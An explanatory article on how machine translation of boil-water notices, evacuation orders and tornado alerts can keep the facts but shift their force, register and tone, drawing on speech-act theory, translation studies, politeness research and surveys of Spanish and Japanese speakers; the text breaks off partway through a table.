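# Tone and register in machine translation of public warnings and health messages

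## What must a translated warning keep besides its facts?

Authorities issue public warnings and health messages to tell people about a danger and what to do about it. A weather service sends them before a flood, a health department during an outbreak, and a water utility after a pipe breaks. When residents read different languages, someone has to translate the notice, often in a hurry, and machine translation is usually the fastest way. The first thing to check is whether the place, date and danger are correct. The translation must also preserve whether the authority is ordering, forbidding, warning, advising or reassuring, because a human or machine translator can get every fact right and still turn an order into a suggestion.

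A constructed example shows how. A water utility publishes this notice in English:

> Boil all tap water for one minute before drinking it. Do not give unboiled water to infants. We expect the supply to be safe again by Thursday.

A translation system renders it into another language, and a bilingual reader puts the result back into English as literally as possible:

> It is a good idea to boil all tap water for one minute before drinking it. It is better not to give unboiled water to infants. We expect the supply to be safe again by Thursday.

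A second system keeps the orders and changes the last sentence:

> Boil all tap water for one minute before drinking it. Do not give unboiled water to infants. We promise that the supply will be safe again by Thursday.

Both translations still mention tap water, one minute of boiling, infants and Thursday, so someone checking only those points might well pass both. But a resident who reads only the first could reasonably treat boiling as optional, and one who reads only the second could stop boiling on Thursday morning without waiting to hear that the water is clean.

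The example is close to what American utilities send out. The template in the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Revised Public Notification Handbook* (2015) has the order in capitals, "DO NOT DRINK THE WATER WITHOUT BOILING IT FIRST", followed by the instruction to boil it for one minute. TCEQ, the Texas environmental regulator, lists infants first among people at greater risk from contaminated water. The *Boil Water Notice* from West Virginia's health department (DHHR) has two neighbouring sentences that differ in just the way the second mistranslation ignores: "We will inform you when you no longer need to boil your water" is a promise, while "We anticipate resolving the problem within" some stated time is a forecast. A translator who put both into a plain future tense could easily erase the difference.

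### Force

The two translations lose force, which is what a message does to its reader (order, forbid, warn, advise, reassure) and how strongly. "Force" is short for "pragmatic force"; pragmatics is the study of what people do with sentences, as opposed to what the sentences literally mean. The idea goes back to the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). Austin distinguished three acts that a speaker performs at once, a division that has "something like canonical status", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012). The locutionary act is saying meaningful words, the illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying them, and the perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying them. When the utility publishes "Boil all tap water", its locutionary act is producing an English sentence about boiling water,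 its illocutionary act is ordering residents to boil their water, and its perlocutionary act is getting some of them to boil it, frightening others and perhaps annoying a few.

*Speech Acts*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a test for telling illocutionary acts from perlocutionary ones. A speaker can urge someone to shut a door by saying "I hereby urge you to shut the door", but nobody can persuade by saying "I hereby persuade you". Urging is therefore illocutionary and persuading perlocutionary. The utility can likewise order people to boil water simply by publishing the order, but even if a translator keeps the order intact, readers may still not follow it because they distrust the utility or have no stove. Reassurance is harder to classify, since an agency can offer it explicitly and leave its readers no calmer.

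In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), Austin's student John Searle writes a speech act as F(p), where p is the content and F is the force the speaker gives it. If p is "the supply is safe again by Thursday", the English original of the boil-water notice is *expect*(p) and the second mistranslation is *promise*(p).

Searle thought the word "force" was misleading because it suggests a single scale from weak to strong. He counted at least twelve ways in which speech acts differ and based his classification mainly on three. The first is the point of the act, such as getting the hearer to do something. The second is the state of mind the speaker expresses. The third is direction of fit, which is whether the words have to match the world or the world has to match the words. He explained it with a story borrowed from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while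 a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. At the checkout the two lists are identical. If both say bacon but the shopper actually took pork chops, the detective can fix the mistake by correcting his list, while the shopper has to change what he bought.

| Sentence | Point | What has to match what | State of mind expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Boil all tap water" | get the reader to act | the world must come to match the words | wanting |
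| "It is a good idea to boil all tap water" | the same, presented more weakly | the same | wanting, less strongly |
| "We expect the supply to be safe by Thursday" | describe how things will be | the words must match the world | belief |
| "We promise that the supply will be safe by Thursday" | bind the utility | the world must come to match the words | intention |

The two mistranslations are errors of different kinds. The first keeps the point of the original but weakens it, much as Searle's "I suggest we go to the movies" differs from "I insist that we go to the movies". The second changes the point itself. If the water is still contaminated on Thursday, a utility that made a forecast was mistaken and can issue a new one, but a utility that made a promise has broken it. A scale from "mild" to "strong" would measure the first error but miss what is wrong with the second.

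A warning is hard to classify because it usually has two purposes. Searle listed five things we do with language, in a passage quoted on a Monash University linguistics page: we tell people how things are, try to get them to do things, commit ourselves to doing things, express feelings, and bring about changes by speaking. He added that we often do several at once. Somebody who warns that the water is contaminated describes the water and, in most settings, also tries to stop people drinking it.

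An accurate translation can still lose a warning's force, meaning whether it serves as a prediction, a command or a promise. The philosopher L. J. Cohen argued in 1964 that a sentence's meaning already settles its force, in which case a translator who kept the meaning would keep the force too. This is nearly right for "We promise that…", since the word "promise" is there to translate. The usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives, is that the same words can do different things. "You'll be more punctual in the future" may be a prediction, a command or a threat. Similarly, "The supply will be safe again by Thursday" could be a utility's forecast or its commitment. When the force depends on the grammar or the situation, a translator can lose it without mistranslating any word that a fact-checker would look at.

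Philosophers still argue over the first of Austin's three acts, the locutionary act. Searle held that it is not distinct from the second, the illocutionary act, and *Austin vs. Searle on locutionary and illocutionary acts* (2024) re-examines his objection. The distinction between what a speaker does and what follows from it is much less disputed, and it is the one that matters for a warning.

### Register and tone

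Another of Searle's dimensions is the standing of speaker and hearer. A general who asks a private to clean up the room is probably giving an order, while a private who asks a general to do so is at most making a request. A utility has the standing to give orders about tap water, and residents recognise that standing partly from its register, the kind of language it uses.

Register is the variety of language suited to a situation, such as official, medical, familiar or intimate. *Progress and tensions in modelling register as a semantic configuration* quotes the linguist M. A. K. Halliday's 1978 definition, which ties register to the meanings that people in a culture typically associate with a type of situation. Halliday also regarded "a register" as a term of convenience because the variation is continuous, with no sharp border between official and familiar language.

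Halliday described situations by their field, tenor and mode, and House (2001), in *Translation Quality Assessment*, built a method of comparing translations with their originals on these three dimensions. *Field* is the subject matter and the social activity, including how specialised the vocabulary is. The boil-water notice is about drinking-water safety and uses words that anyone knows. *Tenor* is the relation between the parties, including their relative power, social distance, emotional charge and formality. In the notice, a public body addresses residents it does not know but has authority over on this matter. *Mode* is the channel, spoken or written, and how far the text lets the reader take part. A printed leaflet and a text for loudspeaker vans differ in mode even if they contain the same facts.

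Force and register can vary separately. "Consumers may wish to consider boiling their water" is official and weak, while "Boil your water, love, and don't give the baby any from the tap" is familiar and firm. But changing the register often changes the force, and vice versa, because readers judge whether something is an order partly by who seems to be giving it.

Tone is the attitude a reader hears in a message, such as seriousness, calm, alarm or condescension, whether or not the writer intended it. The critic I. A. Richards used the word more narrowly. His *Practical Criticism* (1929) divides meaning into sense, feeling, tone and intention. *IA Richards' concept of four kinds of meaning* (2016) explains "feeling" as the writer's attitude to the subject and "tone" as the attitude to the reader. In Richards's terms, an alarmed notice would show feeling and a condescending one would show tone.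 The definition here follows ordinary usage and covers both.

There is some direct evidence that a machine translation can keep the meaning of a text but get the tone wrong. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) had native speakers of French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese score machine translations from English out of 100, once for preserving the meaning and once for suiting the intended audience and purpose. The two scores mostly rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.86), but they differed by more than 20 points on 12% of items. One Khmer translation got 100 for meaning and 50 for suitability, with the comment "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh". The study had only one rater per language, and the gaps were most common in everyday conversation, which is quite different from an official warning. It is therefore good evidence that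 such mismatches occur, but little evidence of how often they occur in public notices.

### Three accounts of a good translation

Translation scholars have offered several accounts of what a translation must keep besides facts, and three of them recur in work on machine translation.

In *Principles of Correspondence* (1964), the American linguist and Bible translator Eugene Nida contrasted formal equivalence, which stays close to the form and content of the original, with dynamic equivalence, which aims to have the same effect on the reader. In excerpts reproduced by Bible Research, a website on Bible translation, he says that new readers should have substantially the same relation to the message as the first readers had to the original. He approved of a New Testament version that turns "greet one another with a holy kiss" into "give one another a hearty handshake all around", but he also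 required a translation to reflect the meaning and intent of the source.

The standing objection to judging a translation by its effect on readers is that nobody can check whether it affects them as the original did. Matthew Arnold pointed out in the nineteenth century that no one can tell a translator how Homer affected the Greeks. House argues more generally that researchers have tried many tests of readers' responses and that none has captured anything as complex as the quality of a translation. Arnold's difficulty is smaller for a boil-water notice, because its first readers live nearby and can answer questions, but House's objection still applies.

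House's alternative is to compare texts by working out the original's function from its field, tenor, mode and genre, then checking whether the translation has the same function. What this requires depends on the kind of translation. A *covert* translation works in its own community as if it had been written there. The translator may change the wording and even the register to suit local conventions, applying what House calls a cultural filter, but the genre and function have to match the original's. She wants translators to presume that the two cultures are compatible and make such changes only when research shows otherwise. An *overt* translation lets readers see a text that was addressed to somebody else. A boil-water notice for residents calls for a covert translation. If the same notice were evidence in a lawsuit, the court would want an overt one that kept the original register. A simplified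 edition for children would be neither, because its new purpose makes it what House calls a version.

Hans Vermeer put a translation's purpose first and called it the *skopos*, from the Greek. In the book he wrote with Katharina Reiß, published in German in 1984, the highest rule is that this purpose, which depends on the intended readers, determines how to translate. The English edition, *Towards a General Theory of Translational Action* (Reiß and Vermeer, 2014), uses the first chapter of Genesis as an example. Someone translating it as a magical text should put the sound of the words before their sense, and someone translating it as information should do the reverse. A text therefore has no single correct translation, and Reiß and Vermeer do not treat sameness of effect as an absolute requirement. House objects that they never define "function" precisely and that they reduce the original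 to an offer of information, which the translator may accept or reject.

Nida would require that readers of the translated boil-water notice respond to the order and the forecast much as readers of the English do. House would require that the translation function as an official boil-water notice for its new readers, even if the phrasing has to change. Vermeer would ask whom the translation is for and what it should achieve among them, and would judge it on that basis. People disagree about which of the three a language model should follow.

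### How the software produces a translation

Two kinds of system translate these messages. One is the dedicated translation model, such as Meta's NLLB, which learns from parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations. Training adjusts the model to give a high probability to the paired translation of each source sentence. It builds its output piece by piece, each time choosing a likely next word or part of a word given the source sentence and what it has produced so far. Its input is essentially the sentence and the name of the target language. Merx and colleagues describe this as a function from source to target, *t* = *f*(*s*), with no term for purpose. Some developers have added a label for, say, formal or informal output, but a label gives the model much less information than a description of the situation would.

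A general large language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text in many languages, and then learns to follow instructions. It also writes piece by piece, but it can do more than translate, and the user can describe the audience and purpose in the same request as the text. The translation *t* therefore depends on both the source text *s* and the instruction *c*, or *t* = *f*(*s*, *c*). In one of Merx and colleagues' examples, a model given only the sentence "I am glad that you agree" addressed the reader in French with the formal *vous*. When told that the sentence was a casual, sarcastic message between two friends, it switched to the familiar *tu* and a lighter phrasing. A utility could in principle use the instruction to explain that the first two sentences of its warning are orders and the third is a forecast.

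Both kinds of system depend on how much text exists to learn from. A low-resource language has little digital text to train models on, but it may have many speakers. Javanese, for example, has tens of millions. Merx and colleagues rank their five languages, from most resources to least, as French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese. French and Ukrainian express formality largely through a choice between two pronouns. Khmer and Javanese have elaborate systems of honorifics and speech levels, so the two languages in this group with the least text to learn from also give a translator the most ways to misjudge the reader.

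## Which words and grammar carry urgency, obligation and reassurance?

English readers take "Boil all tap water" as an order because the verb is imperative, and "We expect" as a forecast because of the verb "expect". Headline words, "must" and "may", politeness, the word for "you", layout and voice also affect a warning's force. A translator who matches these item by item can easily change that force, because the other language may lack the category, require a choice that English leaves open, or have a nearest word with a different social meaning.

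### Signal words

A signal word is the headline word that ranks a hazard. In US weather alerts, a watch means that a hazard is possible and a warning means that it is imminent or happening. Everyday English doesn't rank "warning" above "watch", so readers learn the ranking from the weather service, and Spanish has no ready-made pair to match it. In *Translating Watches and Warnings*, Carreno (2020) described this problem from her work at the Spanish-language station Univision Dallas. Her company used *aviso* for "warning" because somebody there had once decided on it, while other stations used *alerta* or *advertencia*. The National Weather Service prescribed no term. *Aviso* can mean any sort of notice, and Carreno found it "very passive" for a tornado. That is one professional's impression, though researchers have since surveyed Spanish speakers on the same question.

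Until May 2021, a Japanese town could issue a 避難勧告 (*hinan kankoku*, evacuation advisory) or the stronger 避難指示 (*hinan shiji*, evacuation instruction). According to *Bill for the Partial Revision of the Basic Act on Disaster Management* on DINF, a Japanese disability-information site, the public did not fully understand the difference and most people affected by disasters had left late, so the government merged the two under the name *shiji*. Japan's Cabinet Office (2021) translates *shiji* as "instruction", while Nagahama City's *Evacuation advisories are unified into Evacuation Order* (2024) uses "order". According to an older guide in The Japan Times, Japan issues no formal evacuation orders, and an instruction is the strongest form of advisory. English readers may therefore take "order" to imply a legal compulsion that does not exist, and may take "instruction" to mean guidance on how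 to evacuate.

In May 2026, Japan added a Level 4 weather alert, 危険警報 (*kiken keihō*). The English name is "danger warning" in Jiji Press' *Japan to Switch to Revamped Weather Warning System* and "Urgent Warning" on PreventionWeb, a disaster-risk site. Someone who read both could take them for two different alerts without the level number, which a translator can simply copy.

### Must, should, may and "not required"

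During the Covid-19 pandemic, Google's software translated "the vaccine is not required" on the Virginia Department of Health's website as "la vacuna no es necesaria", the Richmond station WRIC reported. Rebecca Vargas-Jackson of the state's vaccination advisory group, whom the American Translators Association cites, said the English meant only that the vaccine wasn't mandatory. *Necesaria* can translate "required", but on its own it is closer to "needed", so Spanish readers could conclude that they didn't need a vaccine that health experts highly recommended. *No es obligatoria* would have conveyed that the vaccine was optional without suggesting that it was unnecessary. The translation error changed the message's force as well as its meaning, but neither WRIC nor the association estimates how many readers it misled.

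Translating "must not" word for word into German changes its meaning. "Sie müssen das Wasser nicht trinken" combines *müssen*, the cognate of "must", with *nicht* ("not"), but it means "You do not have to drink the water". A prohibition needs a different verb, *dürfen*, as in "Sie dürfen das Wasser nicht trinken".

The English words "may" and "should" each have more than one meaning, and translators sometimes have to choose between them. "Residents may return on Thursday" could give permission or state a possibility. Mandarin uses 可以 (*kěyǐ*) for permission and 可能 (*kěnéng*) for possibility, so the translator has to know which the authority meant. "Should" gives advice in "You should boil the water" and makes a forecast in "The water should be safe by Thursday". Spanish *debería* covers both, but Japanese normally uses ほうがいい (*hō ga ii*, "it would be better to") for the advice and はず (*hazu*,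 "I have reason to expect") for the forecast.

### Commands, requests and "please"

Most research on how people soften commands starts from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's *Politeness* (1987), which Shigemitsu, in *Perspective Difference in 'Bald on Record' between Japanese and English Speakers*, sets out before testing it on Japanese. In this theory everyone has two kinds of "face". Positive face is the wish for others' approval, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. An order threatens negative face, and the speaker estimates how seriously:

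W = D(S, H) + P(H, S) + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much of an imposition the culture considers the act. As their sum, W, rises, speakers move from a bare "Do X!" to friendly or deferential phrasing, and then to hints. Hints are poorly suited to evacuation messages because the speaker "cannot be held to a particular intent", according to the University of Southampton's *Face Threatening Acts* (2009).

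According to Brown and Levinson, people drop polite softening in emergencies, when speed matters and both sides know it, and adding it back would make the message sound less urgent. Shigemitsu cites their contrast between "Help!" and "Please help me, if you would be so kind". On this account, a translator who adds "please" to a warning weakens it.

Languages differ in how much softening is normal. The best-known comparison began with Blum-Kulka and Olshtain's *Requests and apologies* (1984). In this kind of study, people typically read a short scene and write what they would say, and researchers sort the answers into direct requests ("Clean up the mess"), conventionally indirect ones ("Could you clean up the mess?") and hints. *Australian English Requests*, from CARLA, a language-teaching centre at the University of Minnesota, summarises the 1984 results. It reports that indirect requests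 reached 90% in Australian English, the least direct variety in a comparison that also included Hebrew, Canadian French and Argentinian Spanish.

Chalupnik (2011), in *Realisation of requests and criticisms in Polish and British English*, lists Spanish, Greek, Polish, Russian and Hebrew as languages whose speakers make more direct requests than English speakers do. *Linguistic Politeness in Britain and Uruguay*, which uses role-plays, also found that English and Spanish speakers chose different levels of directness. But when Ogiermann (2009), in *Politeness and in-directness across cultures*, gave speakers of English, German, Polish and Russian the same scene, the four groups largely agreed on conventionally indirect requests, so directness depends on the situation as well as the language.

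House and Kádár, in *Cross-Cultural Pragmatics*, match the English "Can you open the window?" with the Chinese imperative 帮我打开窗户 (*bāng wǒ dǎkāi chuānghu*, "help me open the window"). If a council writes "Could residents please keep the storm drains clear?", English readers will probably understand it as an instruction. If a translator keeps the question form in a language where officials would use an imperative, readers may think they have a choice. Conversely, an ordinary imperative translated literally into English can become a brusque command. Making everything indirect does not solve this, since Blum-Kulka (1987), in *Indirectness and politeness in requests*, argued from experiments with Hebrew and English speakers that indirect requests are not necessarily polite.

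These studies are about everyday favours between individuals, such as lifts and borrowed notes. We can learn from them what softeners mean in each language, but much less about how an authority phrases an evacuation message, where English speakers also drop the softeners.

Critics of Brown and Levinson doubt that people everywhere soften their language for the same reason. Sachiko Ide and Yoshiko Matsumoto objected in the late 1980s that Japanese speakers choose polite forms largely by convention, according to each person's place in the group, whether or not they are protecting anyone's freedom of action. Murahata (2026), in *Reconsidering Urgency and Efficiency in Bald-on-Record Utterances*, extends the objection to emergencies, arguing from theory, without measurements, that concern for harmony restrains Japanese speakers even when the situation is urgent. In Shigemitsu's classroom exercises,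 her students accepted *Tobidasuna!* ("Don't run out!") when a car was approaching fast, but otherwise found bare imperatives acceptable mainly towards people of lower rank.

If the critics are right, a polite ending may be the normal form of a public order in Japanese and not a softener at all. Official practice points the same way. Chiba Prefecture's *広報文例* ("model announcements") has scripts for towns to broadcast when a tsunami is coming, and the standard script for even the highest level of warning ends its instructions in *-te kudasai*, which dictionaries gloss as "please". A second script for the same warning uses commands. English "Evacuate" could correspond to any of these:

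| Japanese | Literal sense | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 避難してください (*hinan shite kudasai*) | please evacuate | Chiba's standard scripts |
| 避難せよ (*hinan seyo*) | evacuate! (a stern, bookish command) | Chiba's command scripts |
| 逃げること (*nigeru koto*) | "getting away", phrased like a written rule | television, 2024 |
| 逃げて (*nigete*) | get away! (plain and spoken) | television, 2024 |

A literal translator working from Japanese would write "Please evacuate", which sounds milder in English than the original does in Japanese. A literal translator working from English might choose *hinan seyo* and sound sterner than the author intended.

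The command forms became prominent after March 2011, when some towns used them over loudspeakers during the tsunami. *命令調を使った津波避難の呼びかけ* (2012) ("Tsunami alerts in the imperative") examines these broadcasts. When a tsunami threatened the Noto Peninsula in January 2024, announcers at the public broadcaster NHK forcefully called out *Imasugu nigeru koto!* ("You must get away right now!"). *How the Evacuation Announcement "Imasugu nigeru koto!" Was Perceived* (Nakajima, 2024) reports a national survey in which over 90% of people responded positively, though almost a quarter said broadcasters should not overuse such expressions. Nearly 80% thought the native Japanese word *nigete* conveyed imminent danger better than *hinan*, a word of Chinese origin. Both translate into English as "evacuate" or "get away".

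In Fukumoto's online survey, residents of Wakayama, Kobe and Osaka rated simple polite calls such as 今すぐ逃げてください ("Please get away right now") highly and the clipped 急いで逃げること！ ("Hurry and get away!") poorly. This survey and the earlier one differ in wording and setting, so they don't settle which form is best, but they suggest that a polite ending need not sound weak to Japanese residents. Both measured reactions to messages originally written in Japanese, so the results apply to force and tone, not to translation quality.

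### The word for "you"

English uses "you" to address a child, a stranger or a whole city. Many languages require the writer to choose a form of address, meaning the pronoun, verb ending or honorific that shows the relationship between writer and reader.

German marks formality in the verb as well as the pronoun. To say "boil the water", "Kochen Sie das Wasser ab" addresses a stranger formally, "Koch das Wasser ab" addresses one friend or child, and "Kocht das Wasser ab" addresses several. Spanish has *hierva* for the formal *usted* and *hierve* for the familiar *tú*. Languages differ in how they use formal and familiar forms, and so do speakers of the same language. Many Colombians use *usted* with close friends and family, so a translator can't assume it signals distance.

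Chinese has two words for "you", 你 (*nǐ*) and the respectful 您 (*nín*), but its verbs don't change with the person, so an official notice can leave the pronoun out, as in 请将水煮沸后饮用 ("Please drink the water after boiling it"). 请 (*qǐng*, "please") is routine in such notices, much as *-te kudasai* is in Japanese.

Korean has no such option, because the verb ending marks a speech level. A water utility would normally write 끓이십시오 (*kkeurisipsio*, "boil it", formal) or 끓이세요 (*kkeuriseyo*, polite and more conversational). A parent might say 끓여라 (*kkeuryeora*) to a child. Japanese verb endings work similarly, and Chiba's command scripts drop the polite endings from statements too, so even "a warning is in force" becomes curt.

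The wrong form of address changes the register and often the force as well. An informal imperative from a water company can sound like a friendly tip to some readers and a scolding to others. German and Spanish writers can avoid the pronoun with an infinitive, "Wasser abkochen" or "Hervir el agua", but the result sounds like a label on a packet. English doesn't mark the difference between formal and informal address, so a translation model has to guess, which is partly why models mix the two.

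### Probability words and reassurance

The second mistranslation of the boil-water notice turned a forecast into a promise. Smaller changes in certainty are harder to notice. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses "likely" to mean a probability above 66%, "very likely" above 90% and "virtually certain" above 99%. In *Lost in translation?*, Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) showed seven such expressions to 110 psychology students in London and 84 in Jinan, in eastern China. The Jinan students read the wording in the IPCC's own Chinese report. For each expression, students gave the percentage they thought came closest to what an expert would mean.

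The Chinese report mistranslated "unlikely" with a term that literally means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students took it to mean a probability of zero. Harris and colleagues replaced it with 不大可能 (*bú dà kěnéng*, "not very possible") for the rest of the analysis.

The other result is more troubling for translators because no word was mistranslated. The Chinese students' median reading of "likely" was 50%, of "very likely" 70% and of "virtually certain" 86.5%. British students also strayed from the official definitions, but less. Excluding "as likely as not", their answers were on average 32 points from the midpoint of the scale, compared with 20 for the Chinese students. Only 6% of the Chinese students put all seven expressions in the intended order, compared with 37% of the British students. In a repeat of the study with people in Hyde Park and a park in Jinan, the Chinese medians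 were again 50% for "likely" and 70% for "very likely", and 80% for "virtually certain". But British readers were vaguer than Chinese readers about "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely". One woman thinking aloud said she would give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded positive.

The study examined human translations, so it is not direct evidence about machine translation. But it shows that a forecast can lose strength even when every word is translated by its accepted equivalent. The problem is not limited to Chinese. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues found, across 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, that laypeople generally read the IPCC's probability phrases as closer to 50% than intended. Michael Smithson, a co-author, said in ANU's *Does language impact climate scepticism?*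 that negative phrases made the tendency worse. He suspects that readers are unsure whether the negative is meant to soften a threat, as when we call a cruel person "not very kind".

Negative wording also changes what readers think about. In an experiment in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, people completed statements of roughly equal probability by adding a reason. After negative phrases, they mostly gave reasons why the event might not happen ("It is far from the river"). After positive phrases, they mostly gave reasons why it might ("It is close to the river"). A translator who turns "There is a small chance of flooding" into "Flooding is unlikely" keeps the probability but encourages readers to stay put.

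Small adverbs often convey reassurance. When a tsunami from a distant earthquake is still hours away, Chiba Prefecture's script keeps the word "warning" and the same *-te kudasai* ending, but it leaves out "immediately" and asks residents to evacuate 慌てず (*awatezu*) while calling out to their neighbours. *Awatezu* means roughly "without getting flustered", so "calmly" is probably closer in tone than "don't panic", which brings up panic rather than fluster.

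### Order, capitals and voice

English puts the command first, as in "Boil all tap water…". Japanese puts the verb last, so the word order of 水道水は飲む前に1分間沸騰させてください is "tap water, before drinking, for one minute, please boil". If a phone cuts the message short, the reader sees the details but not the instruction. In German, losing the last word of "Trinken Sie das Wasser nicht" ("Do not drink the water") changes the meaning to "Drink the water".

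Writers can make a warning more urgent by putting the command earlier. In Chiba's command script for a major tsunami, "Evacuate with all haste" comes straight after the announcement of the warning, whereas the standard script gives the height of the wave first. The command script also omits the height and the advice not to flee by car, so it is more urgent but less informative. Writers can also use a short noun phrase. Shigemitsu recommends one ending in *kinshi* ("prohibited") for a campus sign whose author had obscured a ban on noise with honorifics. A water notice can use the four-character phrase 飲用禁止 (*inyō kinshi*, "drinking prohibited").

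The EPA uses capitals for emphasis in "DO NOT DRINK THE WATER WITHOUT BOILING IT FIRST", but Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic scripts have no capitals. A translator can use bold type, colour or a box instead, but software that handles only plain text will lose the emphasis.

In speech, announcers add urgency with pitch, loudness and pace. NHK's announcers did so in 2024, but the survey asked about voice and wording together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. A written translation carries none of this unless the agency adds instructions for the announcer or the synthetic voice. In some languages, pitch also distinguishes words, such as Mandarin 买 (*mǎi*, "buy") and 卖 (*mài*, "sell"), so a speaker who sounds alarmed still has to keep the tones distinct. If the translation has more syllables than the original, an announcer with a fixed slot must either speak faster or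 cut something.

### The boil-water notice in Spanish

Here is the English notice again: "Boil all tap water for one minute before drinking it. Do not give unboiled water to infants. We expect the supply to be safe again by Thursday." A translator into Spanish has to make the following choices, mostly without guidance from the English wording.

| English | Decision | Options and what changes |
|---|---|---|
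| "Boil" | Who is "you"? | *hierva* (formal, one reader), *hiervan* (several readers), *hierve* (familiar), *herví* (familiar, Argentina), *hervid* (familiar plural, Spain) |
| "Boil" | Address the reader at all? | *hervir* avoids "you" and sounds like a label; *debe hervir* ("you must boil") spells out the duty |
| "Do not give" | Same "you" as before? | *no dé*, *no den*, *no des*; a mismatch with the first sentence suggests two authors |
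| "tap water" | Which region? | *agua de la llave* in Mexico, *agua del grifo* in Spain |
| "drinking" | Which region? | *tomar* is usual in much of Latin America, *beber* in Spain |
| "infants" | Medical or everyday? | *lactantes* is clinical, *bebés* is what parents say |
| "We" | Who is forecasting? | *prevemos* ("we forecast") or the impersonal *se prevé* ("it is forecast") |
| "expect" | How confident? | *esperamos* means both "we expect" and "we hope"; *prevemos* is clearly a forecast |
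| "to be" | Which verb mood? | after *prevemos que*, future *volverá a ser* sounds surer than subjunctive *vuelva a ser* |
| "supply… safe" | Safe to drink, or reliable? | *suministro seguro* can mean a dependable supply; *agua potable* is drinkable water |
| "by Thursday" | Is Thursday included? | *para el jueves* is loose, *a más tardar el jueves* is a firm limit, *antes del jueves* excludes Thursday |

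For a utility writing to households in Texas, many of them of Mexican origin, a reasonable result is:

> Hierva toda el agua de la llave durante un minuto antes de tomarla. No les dé agua sin hervir a los bebés. Prevemos que el agua vuelva a ser potable para el jueves.

Most of these choices affect register, and a competent translator who knows the readers can make them. *Esperamos* is the riskiest because it is the obvious translation of "we expect" but can also mean "we hope", which makes the forecast sound less certain. The translator can't clarify the deadline, because only the utility knows whether it means Thursday morning or Thursday night. A firmer phrase than *para el jueves* would commit the utility to something it never wrote.

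## What happens to readers when a translation sounds too mild or too strong?

On 22 May 1987, a tornado destroyed half of Saragosa, a small town in southwest Texas where all but two families were of Mexican descent. In *The Lack of Warnings Before the Saragosa Tornado*, Aguirre (1988) counted 29 dead and 121 injured. The National Weather Service had issued a tornado warning for the area at 7:45 p.m., about 35 minutes before the tornado struck. By 8 p.m. the radio station in Pecos, the county seat, was broadcasting it every six minutes in English and Spanish.

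The Spanish-language operator received the warnings in English by teletype and had to translate them before reading them out. He was in a hurry, the text was technical, and he had to distinguish a watch from a warning. Afterwards he couldn't remember exactly what he had said, but thought it was probably *aviso de tornado*. The sociologist Aguirre thought *aviso* was the wrong word because it means news, advice or information. He thought Spanish had no direct equivalent for "warning" in the sense of a danger that has already appeared. He recommended giving operators approved Spanish texts so that they would only have to add the details of each storm. Thirty-three years later, Carreno was translating warnings in her head at Univision Dallas, sometimes while tracking a tornado on air.

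Aguirre's interviews don't support the conclusion that a mild word caused deaths in Saragosa. None of the 16 residents he interviewed reported hearing the Spanish broadcast. Two had seen the warning on English-language television but didn't know whether it applied to them, because it named parts of a very large county rather than towns. The others had received no official warning. The town had no siren, the sky overhead was clear, and many televisions were probably tuned to Univision, which didn't carry weather warnings at the time. Twenty-two people died in the community centre, where about 100 had gathered for a children's graduation ceremony. The people there learned of the tornado a minute or two before it hit, when a father ran in to fetch his son.

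Aguirre could find only three heads of household whose homes the tornado had destroyed. The others had moved away, so he may have missed people who heard *aviso* and ignored it. Saragosa is good evidence that translating a warning under pressure is hard, but it provides almost no evidence of how listeners react to a mild one.

In other disasters, too, the translation was missing rather than weak. *Millions of Americans don't speak English* (Yoder and Horn-Muller, 2025) describes a Spanish-speaking family in Mayfield, Kentucky, who were slow to act during the tornadoes of December 2021 because they didn't understand the alert or know that they should do anything. In Oklahoma in May 2013, a Spanish-speaking family heard the storm sirens, sheltered from the tornado in a storm drain and died in a flash flood, about which they had no information in Spanish. The sirens conveyed urgency but not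 which danger was coming, so the family protected themselves against the wrong one.

### How urgent the Spanish words sound

Trujillo-Falcón, Gaviria Pabón and colleagues (2022), in *¿Aviso o Alerta?*, tested Aguirre's suspicion about *aviso* on a national sample. In June and July 2021 they surveyed 1,550 English-speaking and 1,050 Spanish-speaking adults in the United States online, each group in its own language. Respondents had to classify two descriptions of tornado alerts as a watch or a warning. In one, tornadoes were possible in and near the area. In the other, a tornado was imminent and people should seek shelter immediately.

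Agencies and broadcasters used several Spanish terms for "watch" and "warning", so the researchers randomly varied which ones appeared in the answer options. Some respondents saw *vigilancia* for "watch" and others saw *amenaza* (literally "threat"). For "warning", they saw either *aviso* or *alerta*.

| Description | Answer | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes possible | watch (correct) | 66% | 38% |
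| Tornadoes possible | warning | 28% | 49% |
| Tornadoes possible | don't know | 6% | 13% |
| Tornado imminent | warning (correct) | 79% | 60% |
| Tornado imminent | watch | 16% | 29% |
| Tornado imminent | don't know | 5% | 11% |

Spanish speakers chose the warning word 60% of the time when the tornado was imminent and 49% of the time when it was only possible, a difference of 11 points. For English speakers the difference was 51 points. The Spanish terms therefore distinguished the two kinds of alert much less clearly. Someone who can't tell them apart could wait when a tornado is minutes away or take shelter hours before one might form.

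The words may not be the only cause. "Watch" and "warning" belong to an American system, and people who grew up with it have had years to learn both terms. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues point out that someone from Mexico may know a great deal about earthquakes and very little about tornadoes. The Spanish questions may also have led some people to the wrong answer, because both descriptions began with *Esta alerta* ("This alert"). People whose option for "warning" was *alerta* therefore saw that word in the description of a watch too. The English descriptions also used "alert", but it wasn't one of the English options. The percentages combine all the Spanish pairings, so they don't show whether people understood *alerta* better than *aviso*.

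The researchers then asked the Spanish speakers to rate how urgently each of six words called for protective action, from 1 (not at all urgent) to 5 (extremely urgent).

| Word | Mean urgency | Use in US alerts in 2022 |
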